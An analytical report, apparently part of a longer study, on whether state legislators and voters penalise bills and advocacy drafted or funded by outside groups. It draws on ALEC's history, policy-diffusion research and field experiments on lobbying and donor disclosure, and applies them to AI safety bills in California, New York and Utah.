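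Legislators can have good reasons to object to a copied text whoever wrote it, and votes lost for those reasons are not legitimacy costs. A Missouri governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa also compared the results of copied and original laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation, and told Route Fifty (2022) that copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success.

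### Whether copied bills pass less often

*Copy, Paste, Legislate* identified at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and governors signed more than 2,100 of them. People usually cite the investigation for these two figures. The second is easy to confuse with the number of model bills the journalists collected for the comparison, which was also more than 2,100.

One of the journalists called this the first concrete count of how much legislation special interests write. Farrell (2019), in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, a review of Hertel-Fernandez's book *State Capture*, replied that this was not quite accurate because political scientists had done similar work earlier. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, for example, had estimated that ALEC's proposals led to 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws between 1995 and 2013. Hertel-Fernandez's 2016 dissertation, *Whose Bills?*, also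 gives ALEC's own totals for two years.

| Bills counted | Introduced | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of any group's models, mostly 2010–2018 | at least 10,000 | over 2,100 | 21% |
| Bills derived from ALEC proposals, 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| ALEC's own count, 2008 | 751 | 118 | 16% |
| ALEC's own count, 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |

Bills in general pass at about the same rate as the copies. LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) reports that legislatures pass about 20% of the bills introduced in each two-year period. In *State Legislatures Versus Congress*, Quorum, which sells bill-tracking software, gives an average of about 26% over a decade. But state rates range from under 5% in Minnesota and Missouri to over 60% elsewhere, so the comparison depends on where the copies were introduced.

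Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin measured both rates in the same states and years, which allows a better comparison. Bills derived from ALEC's proposals made up about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted. Allowing for rounding, these bills passed at between three-quarters of the rate of other bills and the same rate. If outside authorship lowers a bill's chance of passing, the effect is small on average.

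That average could still hide a penalty. ALEC picks its states and legislators, and a conservative bill in a conservative legislature should do better than the average bill. If ALEC's bills pass only at the ordinary rate, some penalty might have cancelled out this advantage. Alternatively, free drafts might encourage legislators to introduce bills they do not care much about.

An outside group can also lose in many states and still succeed in others. An early ALEC director pointed out that a company defeated in Kansas, Nebraska and Texas might still win in Arizona, California and New York, because it had "50 shots". Enron, the Texas energy company, used ALEC to promote electricity deregulation in the 1990s, and 24 states adopted some form of it. Oregon adopted only part. The Sierra Club's chapter there, which had fought the proposal, said Enron had tried to impress "podunk Oregon" with its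 own importance. A legitimacy cost would produce complaints like this one, but the chapter also disliked the policy itself.

### What exposure cost ALEC

For decades ALEC avoided attention. Hertel-Fernandez found about four newspaper articles a year on ALEC from the 1970s to the 1990s, a tenth of the coverage that the National Conference of State Legislatures received. ALEC did not publish its members' names and let only members see its model bills. Legislators in states such as South Carolina, Indiana and Colorado exempted it from lobbying disclosure rules.

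That changed in 2012, after a neighbourhood watch coordinator in Florida shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager. The gunman at first relied on Florida's "stand your ground" law, which allows deadly force in self-defence. Progressive groups then discovered that ALEC had promoted similar laws across the country, using a model it had written with the National Rifle Association. Color of Change, a Black advocacy group, urged its supporters to call and email ALEC's corporate members, and a large public employees' union used its influence as a pension investor to press them to leave.

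The Guardian's *ALEC Facing Funding Crisis from Donor Exodus*, based on leaked ALEC documents, reported that the organisation had lost almost 400 legislators in two years and had begun a "Prodigal Son Project" to win companies back. According to Facing South's *Will Trayvon Martin killing bankrupt ALEC?* (2013), membership among legislators fell from 2,200 to 1,810, about 18%, and ALEC's income for the first half of 2013 was $1.4 million, or a third, below its projection. The Center for Public Integrity, citing the Guardian, reported that ALEC had lost more than 60 corporate members since 2011. Fischer, writing for the Center for Media and Democracy, which had campaigned against ALEC, counted over 70 in 2012 and 2013.

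The timing and ALEC's own documents leave little doubt that the campaign caused most of the corporate losses. It is less clear whether those losses count as a legitimacy cost, because companies feared being tied to a gun law that many people blamed for a death, which is partly an objection to the bill's content. People for the American Way and Defenders of Wildlife tried and failed to draw attention to ALEC's corporate backing in 2003, and Color of Change had little success with an earlier campaign against ALEC's voting bills. ALEC had the same corporate backing in every case, but it became damaging only when campaigners could connect it to a killing.

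The exposure led ALEC to close the task force responsible for its gun and voting bills in April 2012, but its other bills continued to pass. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* found that legislators in at least 32 states had introduced ALEC's bill restricting asbestos lawsuits since 2012, and that 12 states had enacted it. Most of the copied bills the journalists counted also date from after the scandal, and industry and conservative groups were the most successful at getting theirs signed. These figures cannot rule out a modest decline, because the journalists' count overlaps with Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's for only about four years and uses a different method.

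ALEC was vulnerable because it relied on money from companies with customers. Facebook (now Meta) and Google announced in 2014 that they would stop working with it, as Hertel-Fernandez noted in *Understaffed state Legislatures* (2014), a summary of his research. This weakness applies differently to the two sides of the AI dispute. Encode's known backers are foundations, which have no customers to lose. Groups that depend on Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or their executives could lose money in a consumer boycott. One such group is Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president funds.

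### States now follow their own party

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied a much larger set of laws, tracing 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 without looking at their wording. For each year and policy, they tested whether the states most like a given state had adopted the policy more often than chance would predict. They defined similarity separately by geography, by population and economy, by presidential vote, and by which party controlled the government.

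Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy. If five of them are among the 15 states nearest to Utah, about as many as chance would produce, the measure is close to 0. If ten are, it is close to its maximum of 1. The study then estimated how much a higher value raised a state's odds of adopting the policy that year.

Until the 1990s, adoption by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy. In the 2010s, the coefficient was 0.42 for nearby states and 0.64 for states under the same party's full control (both the governorship and the legislature). A state with the typical 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year would have about a 7% chance if its neighbours had widely adopted it, and about 9% if states governed by the same party had. States with divided governments did not follow each other.

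Differences between voters do not seem to explain the effect of party control. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' policy views and migration between states, the coefficient for party control barely changed. They also found that, in the past two decades, a state became more likely to pass laws associated with a party when that party moved from sharing power to full control. They do not claim that one state's adoption causes another's, and they name a shared lobbyist as one reason several states might adopt the same law.

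They also simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that began in California. With the pattern of the 1990s, it spread mostly through the West. With the pattern of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. This fits the AI safety bills well, since New York followed California and Utah's bill met resistance. It also means that a Utah bill modelled on a California law would have faced poor odds even without national donors' involvement.

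### The AI bills side by side

Any comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act should include SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 53. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53.

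| Bill | Harm that counts | When an AI's own conduct counts | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | It acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a human doing the same would commit a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | It acts with "no meaningful human intervention", and the test for the crime is the same | 72 hours |
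| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Normally 15 days |

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act share the words "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime specified in the". SB 1047 then names California's Penal Code and the RAISE Act names New York's penal law, after which the wording matches again for more than a dozen words. The journalists' software would have flagged this overlap. New York's drafters evidently worked from the vetoed California bill or a text related to it.

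SB 53 expresses the same idea in different words and lists particular crimes, so string matching would find much less in common between Wiener's own two bills. SB 53's phrase about human oversight combines the wording of the other two bills, which suggests that drafters in the two states were working from overlapping material.

Another reason New York's final law resembles California's SB 53 is that the governor made the resemblance a condition of her signature. A similarity score for the final text would correctly show that New York copied SB 53, but would miss the state's earlier borrowing from a bill that an advocacy group had co-sponsored.

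Utah's HB 286 follows the template of California's SB 53, except for a child-safety plan that has no counterpart in the California law. Critics have said that HB 286 copied SB 53 almost word for word, which would be a fair description of the Massachusetts bill but not of Utah's.

Whether HB 286 counts as a copy may also depend on the measure. In the journalists' system, one long copied passage can give a bill a high score even if much of the rest is new. Cosine similarity, however, would fall as the new text added different words.

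The critics also combine two complaints, that the bill is linked to California, a Democratic state, and that national groups brought it to Utah. Comparing the texts cannot separate the two, because Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53 and also promoted the Utah bill. A Republican who objects to following California might be just as unhappy if a Utah resident had copied the law without outside funding. But a general objection to outside drafts would be odd in a legislature that has passed so many of ALEC's.

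Developers have their own reason to want matching state laws, since a company that sells the same model everywhere can meet one set of duties more cheaply than several. OpenAI uses the phrase "reverse federalism" for the idea that states can create a national standard before Congress does by passing similar laws. When states adopt the same text, part of the pressure for uniformity may come from the companies being regulated. A safety group's draft could spread because a developer finds it tolerable, even if legislators care little about the group.

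### What sponsors knew about their own bills

A legislator can punish a bill for its source only if she knows the source. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* reports interviews with more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation. Another 20 did not know where the bill came from or said they had written at least part of it, and five insisted that the work was their own. Almost all of the sponsors defended copying or had no opinion about it.

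Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican in Pennsylvania, was stunned to learn that he had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other legislator in the country. He had signed most of them after reading short memos that did not name the author of the text. After seeing the list, he said he would reconsider two of the bills. One called for a constitutional convention and was backed by the Koch brothers' political network. He was sure the memo had not mentioned the Kochs, because their name "would have been a show-stopper" for some people.

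Murt's remark is useful because he had supported the bill and was not trying to defeat it. But he was guessing about his colleagues, and his own doubts arose after he learned more about what the two bills did. His case suggests why copied bills might pass at an ordinary rate even if legislators dislike outside funders, since many legislators don't find out who wrote the text until it is too late to matter. The groups behind AI safety bills have been less hidden, at least in Utah, where the press reported on HB 286's backers during the debate.

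Adoption records also leave out legislators who refused to work with a group. If half the legislature refused, the group could still have a respectable success rate with the other half, so measuring refusals requires experiments.

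## Experiments on how legislators respond to outside advocates

Researchers can test whether legislators ignore a group's email because they dislike the sender by randomly choosing which version of a message each office gets. With enough offices, those that get different versions will be similar in party, district and workload, so a difference in their responses probably comes from the message.

### A mass email about AI policy

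The closest test, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), concerns AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all in the country.

The experiment used six versions of an email to legislators. Some told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control emails gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three types had one version that stressed technological competition and one that stressed ethics. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

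Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) report that the ethical and economic versions did equally well with both parties.

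All six versions came from the same think tank, and Schiff and Schiff did not vary its home state or its funding. If legislators distrust national organisations, that distrust would have lowered the response to every version, so comparing the versions would not reveal it. The experiment does show that offices will look at material from a national group when the group sends more than an introduction to itself. But a click takes a second, does not commit the legislator to anything, and may come from a staff member.

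Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, while ALEC's bills did best where legislators had the least time and help. The reason may be that a part-time legislator has no time for a stranger's email but still welcomes a finished draft from an organisation she belongs to. If so, an AI safety group would find legislators in Utah or Nebraska hard to reach by email and would depend heavily on someone those legislators already knew.

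### Endorsements from the other party

Other researchers have varied who endorses a policy. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, surveyed city officials across the country and described what other cities had done about zoning or home foreclosures. The policies were left-leaning, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones in learning about them. The researchers randomly varied whether the description called the policy a success or a failure, and whether it said Republicans or Democrats had adopted it.

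Butler and colleagues report that conservatives became as interested as liberals in the control group when they were told that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had tried it. About two-thirds of these conservatives wanted to learn more. So it mattered who had adopted a policy earlier, but a good result could make up for an unwelcome source.

Officials answering a survey know they are being studied and may exaggerate their party loyalty. Pereira (2021), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, avoided this by working inside a real campaign. In February 2018 Welcoming America, an advocacy group for immigrant inclusion, emailed 18,741 local elected officials in 4,505 communities about its new certification programme. None of them already belonged to its network.

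Each email quoted an endorsement from Salt Lake County, Utah, which had joined with support from both parties, so Pereira could change the endorser without deceiving anyone. Some officials saw the quotation under a Republican's name, some under a Democrat's, and some under both. The wording, county and policy stayed the same.

Of the officials, 38.3% clicked on at least one link. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click when the endorser came from the other party rather than their own, a relative drop of about 11%. An endorsement from both parties did no better than one from the other party alone. The joint endorsement should have helped if officials had used the names only to guess how moderate the policy was, so Pereira suspects that they simply favoured their own party.

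In Pereira's experiment, naming supporters from both parties reduced interest as much as naming a Democrat alone, so it may not be the safest way for a national group to present an AI bill in a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who introduced Utah's HB 286, may have helped the bill more as its only public face than he would have alongside California Democrats. However, the experiment concerned local officials, and Pereira notes that many would already have had firm views on immigration.

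The four-point loss helps estimate how much a funder's name would lower legislators' interest. Most legislators recognise a party label at once, but few are likely to have heard of Hopelab or the Heising-Simons Foundation, so a funder's name would probably lower interest by less than four points. The exception would be a name that also suggested a party, such as George Soros or the Koch brothers.

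Butler and Pereira, in *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?*, distinguish two reasons an official might follow a party label. She may use it to infer what the policy contains, or she may copy her party whatever the policy contains. If she is using it to infer the contents, learning more about the policy should weaken the label's effect. Similarly, a detailed briefing should reduce a legislator's distrust of a nationally funded bill if she is judging its contents by its funder, but not if she objects to national donors being involved in her state at all.

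### Lobbyists who changed no votes

An endorsement can affect whether officials read about a policy without affecting what they do about it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested public support for bills in four experiments with three real lobbyists between 2016 and 2018.

The first experiment took place in the lower house of a Southern state with Republican control, few staff and low pay. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature. The researchers randomly chose 24 legislators for him to meet. He met 22 of them and briefed them on a random four of 16 bills for veterans. A nonpartisan staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then checked who cosponsored each bill.

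The other experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time legislature. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association of colleges, sent legislators research on student aid or building grants and asked them to post on Twitter in support of the spending.

| Experiment | Who gave the information | Public support without it | Public support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
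| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Southern state, 2016 | Caucus staff member, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Northern state, 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | Trade association president, by email | 0% | 0% |

The lobbyists won no measurable support, while the staff member appears to have won a lot. Camp and colleagues suggest that a nonpartisan insider has more credibility than an advocate. If they are right, this is experimental evidence that state legislators give facts less weight when they come from an advocate, because the lobbyists and the staff member presented the same facts.

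However, the staff member happened to present two bills that were already popular. After the researchers adjusted for this, his briefings added 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, while the advocate's subtracted 1.2, with a standard error of 2.1. The gap between them is 5.2 points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(3.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.7,

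so the data fit a true gap anywhere between about −2 and 12 points. There is other evidence that the staff member was persuasive. A year earlier Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, had tested similar briefings by the same man, which raised cosponsorship by about five points from a base of nearly 10%.

Even a real gap would not show that legislators penalize outsiders. The veteran knew the legislators well and had interviewed some of them on his own public access television show. Legislators who discounted him did so because he was an advocate, and they would presumably discount a lobbyist paid entirely by Utah residents too.

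### How much a penalty could cost

If briefings from trusted lobbyists rarely change votes, a lobbyist can't lose many votes by being distrusted. For example, if a briefing from a respected local group wins two votes in a hundred, and legislators give the same briefing half as much weight when it comes from an outside group, the outside group wins one vote in a hundred, one fewer than the local group. If no group's briefings win votes, the outside group loses none, however much legislators distrust it.

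That limit does not apply to retaliation. A legislator who resents a group may oppose a bill she would otherwise have supported, and that loss could exceed anything the group's lobbying could have gained. Support was slightly lower among lobbied legislators in three of the four experiments, but chance could easily explain the differences. The experiments were also a poor test of retaliation, because veterans and colleges have few enemies in a state capitol.

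Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or persuading a committee chair to hear it. Their experiments began after the bills' texts were largely final. National AI groups do much of their work at the drafting stage, so it could hurt them far more if a legislator refuses their draft than if she is sceptical of a briefing.

The null results are also imprecise. The first Northern experiment had a margin of error of nearly three points either way, and a three-point gain could decide a close vote. The researchers could still rule out effects as large as some others have reported. They cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for an education programme by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner. An organisation with no one living near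 the capitol would find that kind of lobbying harder, even if no one objected to its donors.

### Voters recruited by a campaign

Legislators have responded more to their own voters than to outside advocates. When constituents emailed New Hampshire legislators in favour of smoke-free workplace bills, support on the main votes rose by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to *How to get responses from your legislator* (Bergan, 2023). The average legislator got about three messages, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists.

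*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a similar experiment that Bergan ran with Rick Cole in Michigan. In 2011 a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A political consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

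Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Targets above 22 had no extra effect, perhaps because state legislators hear so little from voters on most bills that 22 calls are enough to get their attention.

Bullying had attracted little press coverage and the parties had no fixed positions on it, so Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent or polarised issues. Michigan also has only 148 legislators, too few for a precise estimate. But other evidence is consistent with the result. Camp and colleagues cite a field experiment by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have persuaded some. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri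 state senator, studied real campaigns and found that donations had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, but contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect.

Polls can work in a similar way. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished.

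An outside group can therefore avoid some of the distrust it faces by paying to bring local voters' opinions to legislators, as Encode did in Utah with a poll and text messages. The legitimacy cost could also be largest with this tactic. If calls from voters are worth 12 points and legislators dismiss them on learning that a Washington group arranged them, the group loses all 12. In Michigan a paid firm found the callers and the calls still worked, but the experiment did not vary whether legislators knew about the firm. Butler and Nickerson were academics with no stake in the governor's plan, so a legislator had less reason to doubt their poll than one from a group that wants her vote.

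### When money helps

Ties to money can also help advocates. Scholars Strategy Network describes an experiment in which people seeking meetings with congressional offices gained access more readily when the request described them as donors rather than ordinary constituents. None of the supposed donors was famous or had a surname such as Koch or Soros. In *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), the education advocacy group 50CAN reviews experiments and also concludes that being a constituent or a donor helps people get meetings with elected officials.

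Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing a donor cue, and it found the opposite of a legitimacy cost. But a potential donor can offer a legislator campaign money, while a foundation that funds an advocacy group may offer her only a bill, so the result applies better to super PACs. A group with a poor reputation can still have excellent access. A legislator who dislikes Leading the Future's donors may still meet with its allies because the network can spend heavily for or against her. Its opponents could gain access in the same way through the super PACs that Public First Action funds.

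### Whom legislators say they listen to

Surveys ask legislators directly about their trust, but the answers are harder to interpret than experimental results. After the email experiment, the Purdue researchers and a colleague invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI. About 2% (129) responded, none of them from California or Texas. The survey, described in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), asked them to rank seven sources by how important it was to listen to each on AI. Companies were one source, academics and think tanks another, and advocacy groups and the rest of civil society a third.

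Republicans ranked companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest difference between the parties. Republicans were also more inclined to listen to the public, while Democrats favoured academics and international bodies. The parties agreed about academics on narrower questions, ranking them second on average for AI's ethical and social effects.

If these preferences still hold, industry groups start with an advantage among Republicans that is unrelated to who lives in the state. The survey cannot show whether outside groups are at a disadvantage, because it would put a Utah parents' association and a national group such as Encode in the same category. It is also dated, since legislators answered it in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT and before any frontier AI safety bill.

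Jacobson and colleagues also studied four existing state AI laws. In Idaho, the American Bail Coalition, a trade organisation of bail insurers, was central to drafting a 2019 law that opened pretrial risk-assessment software to public inspection. The software threatened its members' business. A Republican-dominated legislature passed the law unanimously after the bill's author dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. The involvement of a self-interested national group did not prevent agreement there once the content suited both parties. But because the researchers chose only laws that had passed, they could not have found a case where a group's involvement caused a bill to fail.

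Legislators may also describe an advocate differently depending on whether they agree with him. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan showed local elected officials an email from a fictional constituent about the minimum wage and randomly varied which side the writer took. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought he understood the issue less well, was less sincere, held his view less strongly and was less representative of the community. They were also more likely to suspect a form letter. Bergan found that citing research made the writer seem better informed.

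These results make it risky to take legislators' complaints about outsiders at face value. A senator who already opposes HB 286 will tend to see its supporters as unrepresentative, and she may sincerely believe that she opposes the bill because they are outsiders. Her complaint would then result from her opposition and would not be evidence of a legitimacy cost.

### An experiment that would vary the donor

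Researchers have varied the endorser's party, the messenger's job and whether the messenger was a voter or a donor. None of these experiments varied where an advocacy group was based or who funded it. Researchers could adapt Pereira's method to vary both without deception.

Suppose the same national foundation funds two organisations that support the same frontier AI safety bill, one based in the state and one in Washington. Every legislative office would get the same briefing, but researchers would randomise which organisation signed it and whether it included a sentence naming the foundation as the organisation's funder. Comparing responses to the two organisations would measure any penalty for being based out of state, and comparing briefings with and without the sentence would measure any penalty for the donor. Naming the foundation might also hurt only the Washington group, or only the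 local one if legislators felt it had misled them about being local.

Opponents of the bill should take part in a matching experiment with an industry funder. Researchers should also analyse Republicans and Democrats separately, since legislators may infer an advocate's party as well as location from a Washington or California address.

Such an experiment needs many states. With *n* offices in each of two groups and a typical response rate of *p*, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

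2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If researchers emailed 7,300 offices in two equal groups and 10% normally responded, they could detect a difference of about two percentage points, enough to find a donor penalty half the size of Pereira's party penalty. If they instead split Utah's 104 legislators into two equal groups and used an evenly divided vote, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points. An experiment in one state could therefore miss a penalty large enough to defeat most contested bills.

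The best outcomes to measure would be replies, accepted meetings and offers to introduce the bill, because these come early, when lobbying may matter most. Researchers could then follow the bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which record organisations' positions on legislation. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used those records to study which bills advanced. Legislators who compared letters could spoil the experiment, so researchers might have to send the same version to a whole chamber, which would make small penalties harder to detect.

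Who reveals a group's donor may matter too. In Utah, a newspaper publicised the national groups' role. An experiment should therefore have some offices learn the donor's name from the group itself and others from an opponent's letter. Openness about a sender's motives can help, at least when they are personal. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes two trials in which legislators' offices clicked more often on a fact sheet about addiction when the sender explained their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. If offices penalised the group only when an opponent named its donor, the group could avoid much of the penalty by naming the donor first.

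## Experiments and polls on how the public judges outside funders

Researchers have tested voters' reactions to funders more often than legislators'. They usually show everyone the same advertisement and randomly vary the sponsor's name or the information about its donors. Nearly all the advertisements concerned elections. A campaign for a bill, such as Encode's text messages in Utah, has no candidate to help or hurt, so some results apply to it better than others.

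### How insurers' backing guided California voters

The best-known study of voters and funders, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994), uses an exit poll from California's 1988 vote on five car insurance measures, an issue that did not divide the parties. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. The insurers sent some of their money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, so voters could easily mistake the industry's side for their own. The study compared voters by what they knew about each measure's contents and the insurers' position on it.

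jbroad, a blogger who reanalysed the data for the article's 25th anniversary, found a flaw in Lupia's measure of knowledge. It gave credit for blanks, so a voter who answered none of the questions could have scored 13 points, when 10 were enough to count as well informed. The blogger's scale adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The table shows how far each group's votes were, on average over the five measures, from those of people who knew both the contents and the insurers' position.

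| What the voters knew | Gap on Lupia's scale | Gap on the corrected scale |
|---|---|---|
| The insurers' position, but little about the contents | 1 point | 6 points |
| The contents, but not the insurers' position | 15 points | 16 points |
| Little about either | 28 points | 26 points |

On either scale, people who knew only the insurers' position voted more like the best-informed group than people who knew only the contents did. But the best-informed group also knew the insurers' position, so the table may partly show that people who knew it voted alike, whether or not they voted in their own interests. Researchers studying a later California measure, Proposition 7, found that knowing more facts about it did not help people vote in line with their preferences. Lupia also could not randomly assign who learned the insurers' position, so people who knew it may have differed from the rest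 in other ways.

Despite the insurers' spending, voters passed only Proposition 103, which the industry opposed. The industry's backing was a useful cue because most Californians paid premiums and already had an opinion of insurers. Few people in Utah have an opinion of Encode or the Omidyar Network, so learning that either supports a bill would tell most voters there little.

### Why an unknown group can persuade better than a candidate

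Being unfamiliar can even help a sponsor. In a 2012 experiment, Christopher Weber, Johanna Dunaway and Tyler Johnson showed students and other adults campaign advertisements that differed only in the sponsor shown at the end, which was a candidate, the National Rifle Association (NRA) or an unfamiliar interest group. The unfamiliar group's version was the most persuasive because viewers found that sponsor more credible. Perceived credibility averaged only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the experiment, so viewers probably distrusted the unfamiliar group less than the other sponsors but did not trust it much.

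A familiar group's advertisement can also be more persuasive than a candidate's if viewers like the group. In another experiment, adults saw either a real Sierra Club advertisement criticising George W. Bush or the same advertisement edited to look like Al Gore's. Viewers found the environmental group's version more credible and persuasive. They were also slightly worse at identifying its sponsor, so people may not notice who paid for an advertisement even when they have just watched it.

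Groups have a further advantage when they run attack advertisements. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov found in 2012 that an attack from an unknown group helped the candidate it favoured more, on balance, than the same attack from the candidate, because viewers punished the candidate less for it. In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky ran three experiments with identical negative advertisements and found that candidates could benefit when a party, and especially a group, ran the attack. They think many voters do not connect the attack with the candidate it helps.

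Together these results explain how an attack ad from a pleasantly named group can work better than one from a candidate. Viewers know that a candidate gains from attacking a rival, so they discount the attack and may like the candidate less for making it. An unknown group is not on the ballot, has no obvious stake, and, unlike the NRA, has not made enemies. Viewers know only its name, and its organizers can choose one that suggests the group shares viewers' interests.

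A campaign over a bill has no candidate to suffer a backlash, but voters can still trust a sponsor's name too much. Lesenyie's *Reading the Fine Print?* tested advertisements about issues rather than candidates. People generally judged unknown groups credible and accepted their advice, and names such as "Citizens for Safety" could deceive them. When an advertisement named a sponsor they did not find credible, a significant number rejected its argument. Sponsors with poor reputations therefore gain the most from a vague name.

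Committees for ballot measures often use friendly names because they exist for one campaign and have no earlier record. *Reading the Fine Print*, the published version of the study, describes California's Proposition 16, a 2010 measure that would have made it harder for local governments to enter the electricity business. The utility PG&E supplied $46.4 million of the $46.5 million behind the Yes campaign. Voters rejected the measure, so a friendly name and a large budget are not always enough to win.

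Both sides of the AI dispute use names like these. Leading the Future works through super PACs called Think Big and American Mission, and Public First Action supports the Jobs and Democracy PAC and the Defending Our Values PAC. None of the four names mentions AI. If the experiments are a good guide, viewers will give all four the benefit of the doubt, so the names will give neither side an advantage.

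### What disclosure of the donors changes

Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, tested whether an unknown group's attack is less persuasive when people know about the group's donors. They varied what people learned about the interests behind the attack, and those who learned about the donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate.

Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, compared a group's attack with a candidate's and varied whether the group had small or large donors. The group's attack worked better than the candidate's without disclosure and equally well with it. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. This result counts against the idea that voters especially penalize concentrated philanthropy, since they seem to have reacted to learning that a group had financial backers and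 not to how rich the backers were.

A later experiment shows which kinds of disclosure might matter. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about an invented state senate race between the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and his challenger, James Cook. They then watched a professionally made advertisement attacking Erickson. Some saw Cook's name as the sponsor, and others saw a group called USA Forward with one of several disclaimers:

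- The standard disclaimer gave only the group's name.
- A "non-disclosure" disclaimer added that the group does not reveal its donors.
- A "top donor" disclaimer listed two people and two companies that had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each.

Every version of the attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. He kept somewhat more support when the attack came from Cook or when the disclaimer listed the donors. The notice that the group does not reveal its donors barely weakened the attack. Dowling and colleagues suggest the notice may be too subtle for the average voter.

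The evidence for a donor penalty here is weak. The vote for Erickson was significantly higher with the donor list than with the notice of secrecy, but not significantly higher than with the standard disclaimer. About 290 participants saw each of the seven versions. From a starting point of 16% support, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points and will often miss smaller ones. The advertisement also accused Erickson of serving special interests, which may have made viewers think about money in politics whichever disclaimer they saw.

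The direction of the results still gives groups a reason to hide their donors. If voters penalise a group for naming its donors but not for leaving them out, Public First Action and Build American AI both gain by keeping theirs private. The results also count against the idea that a group can avoid a penalty by naming its donors before opponents do, since the donor list in this experiment was part of the group's own advertisement. Dowling and colleagues cite a count from the 2014 state elections in which nonprofits that hid their donors backed the winning side in 63% of the races they spent on, compared with just under half for independent groups overall. The difference is weak evidence that secrecy helps, because those nonprofits may have chosen easier races.

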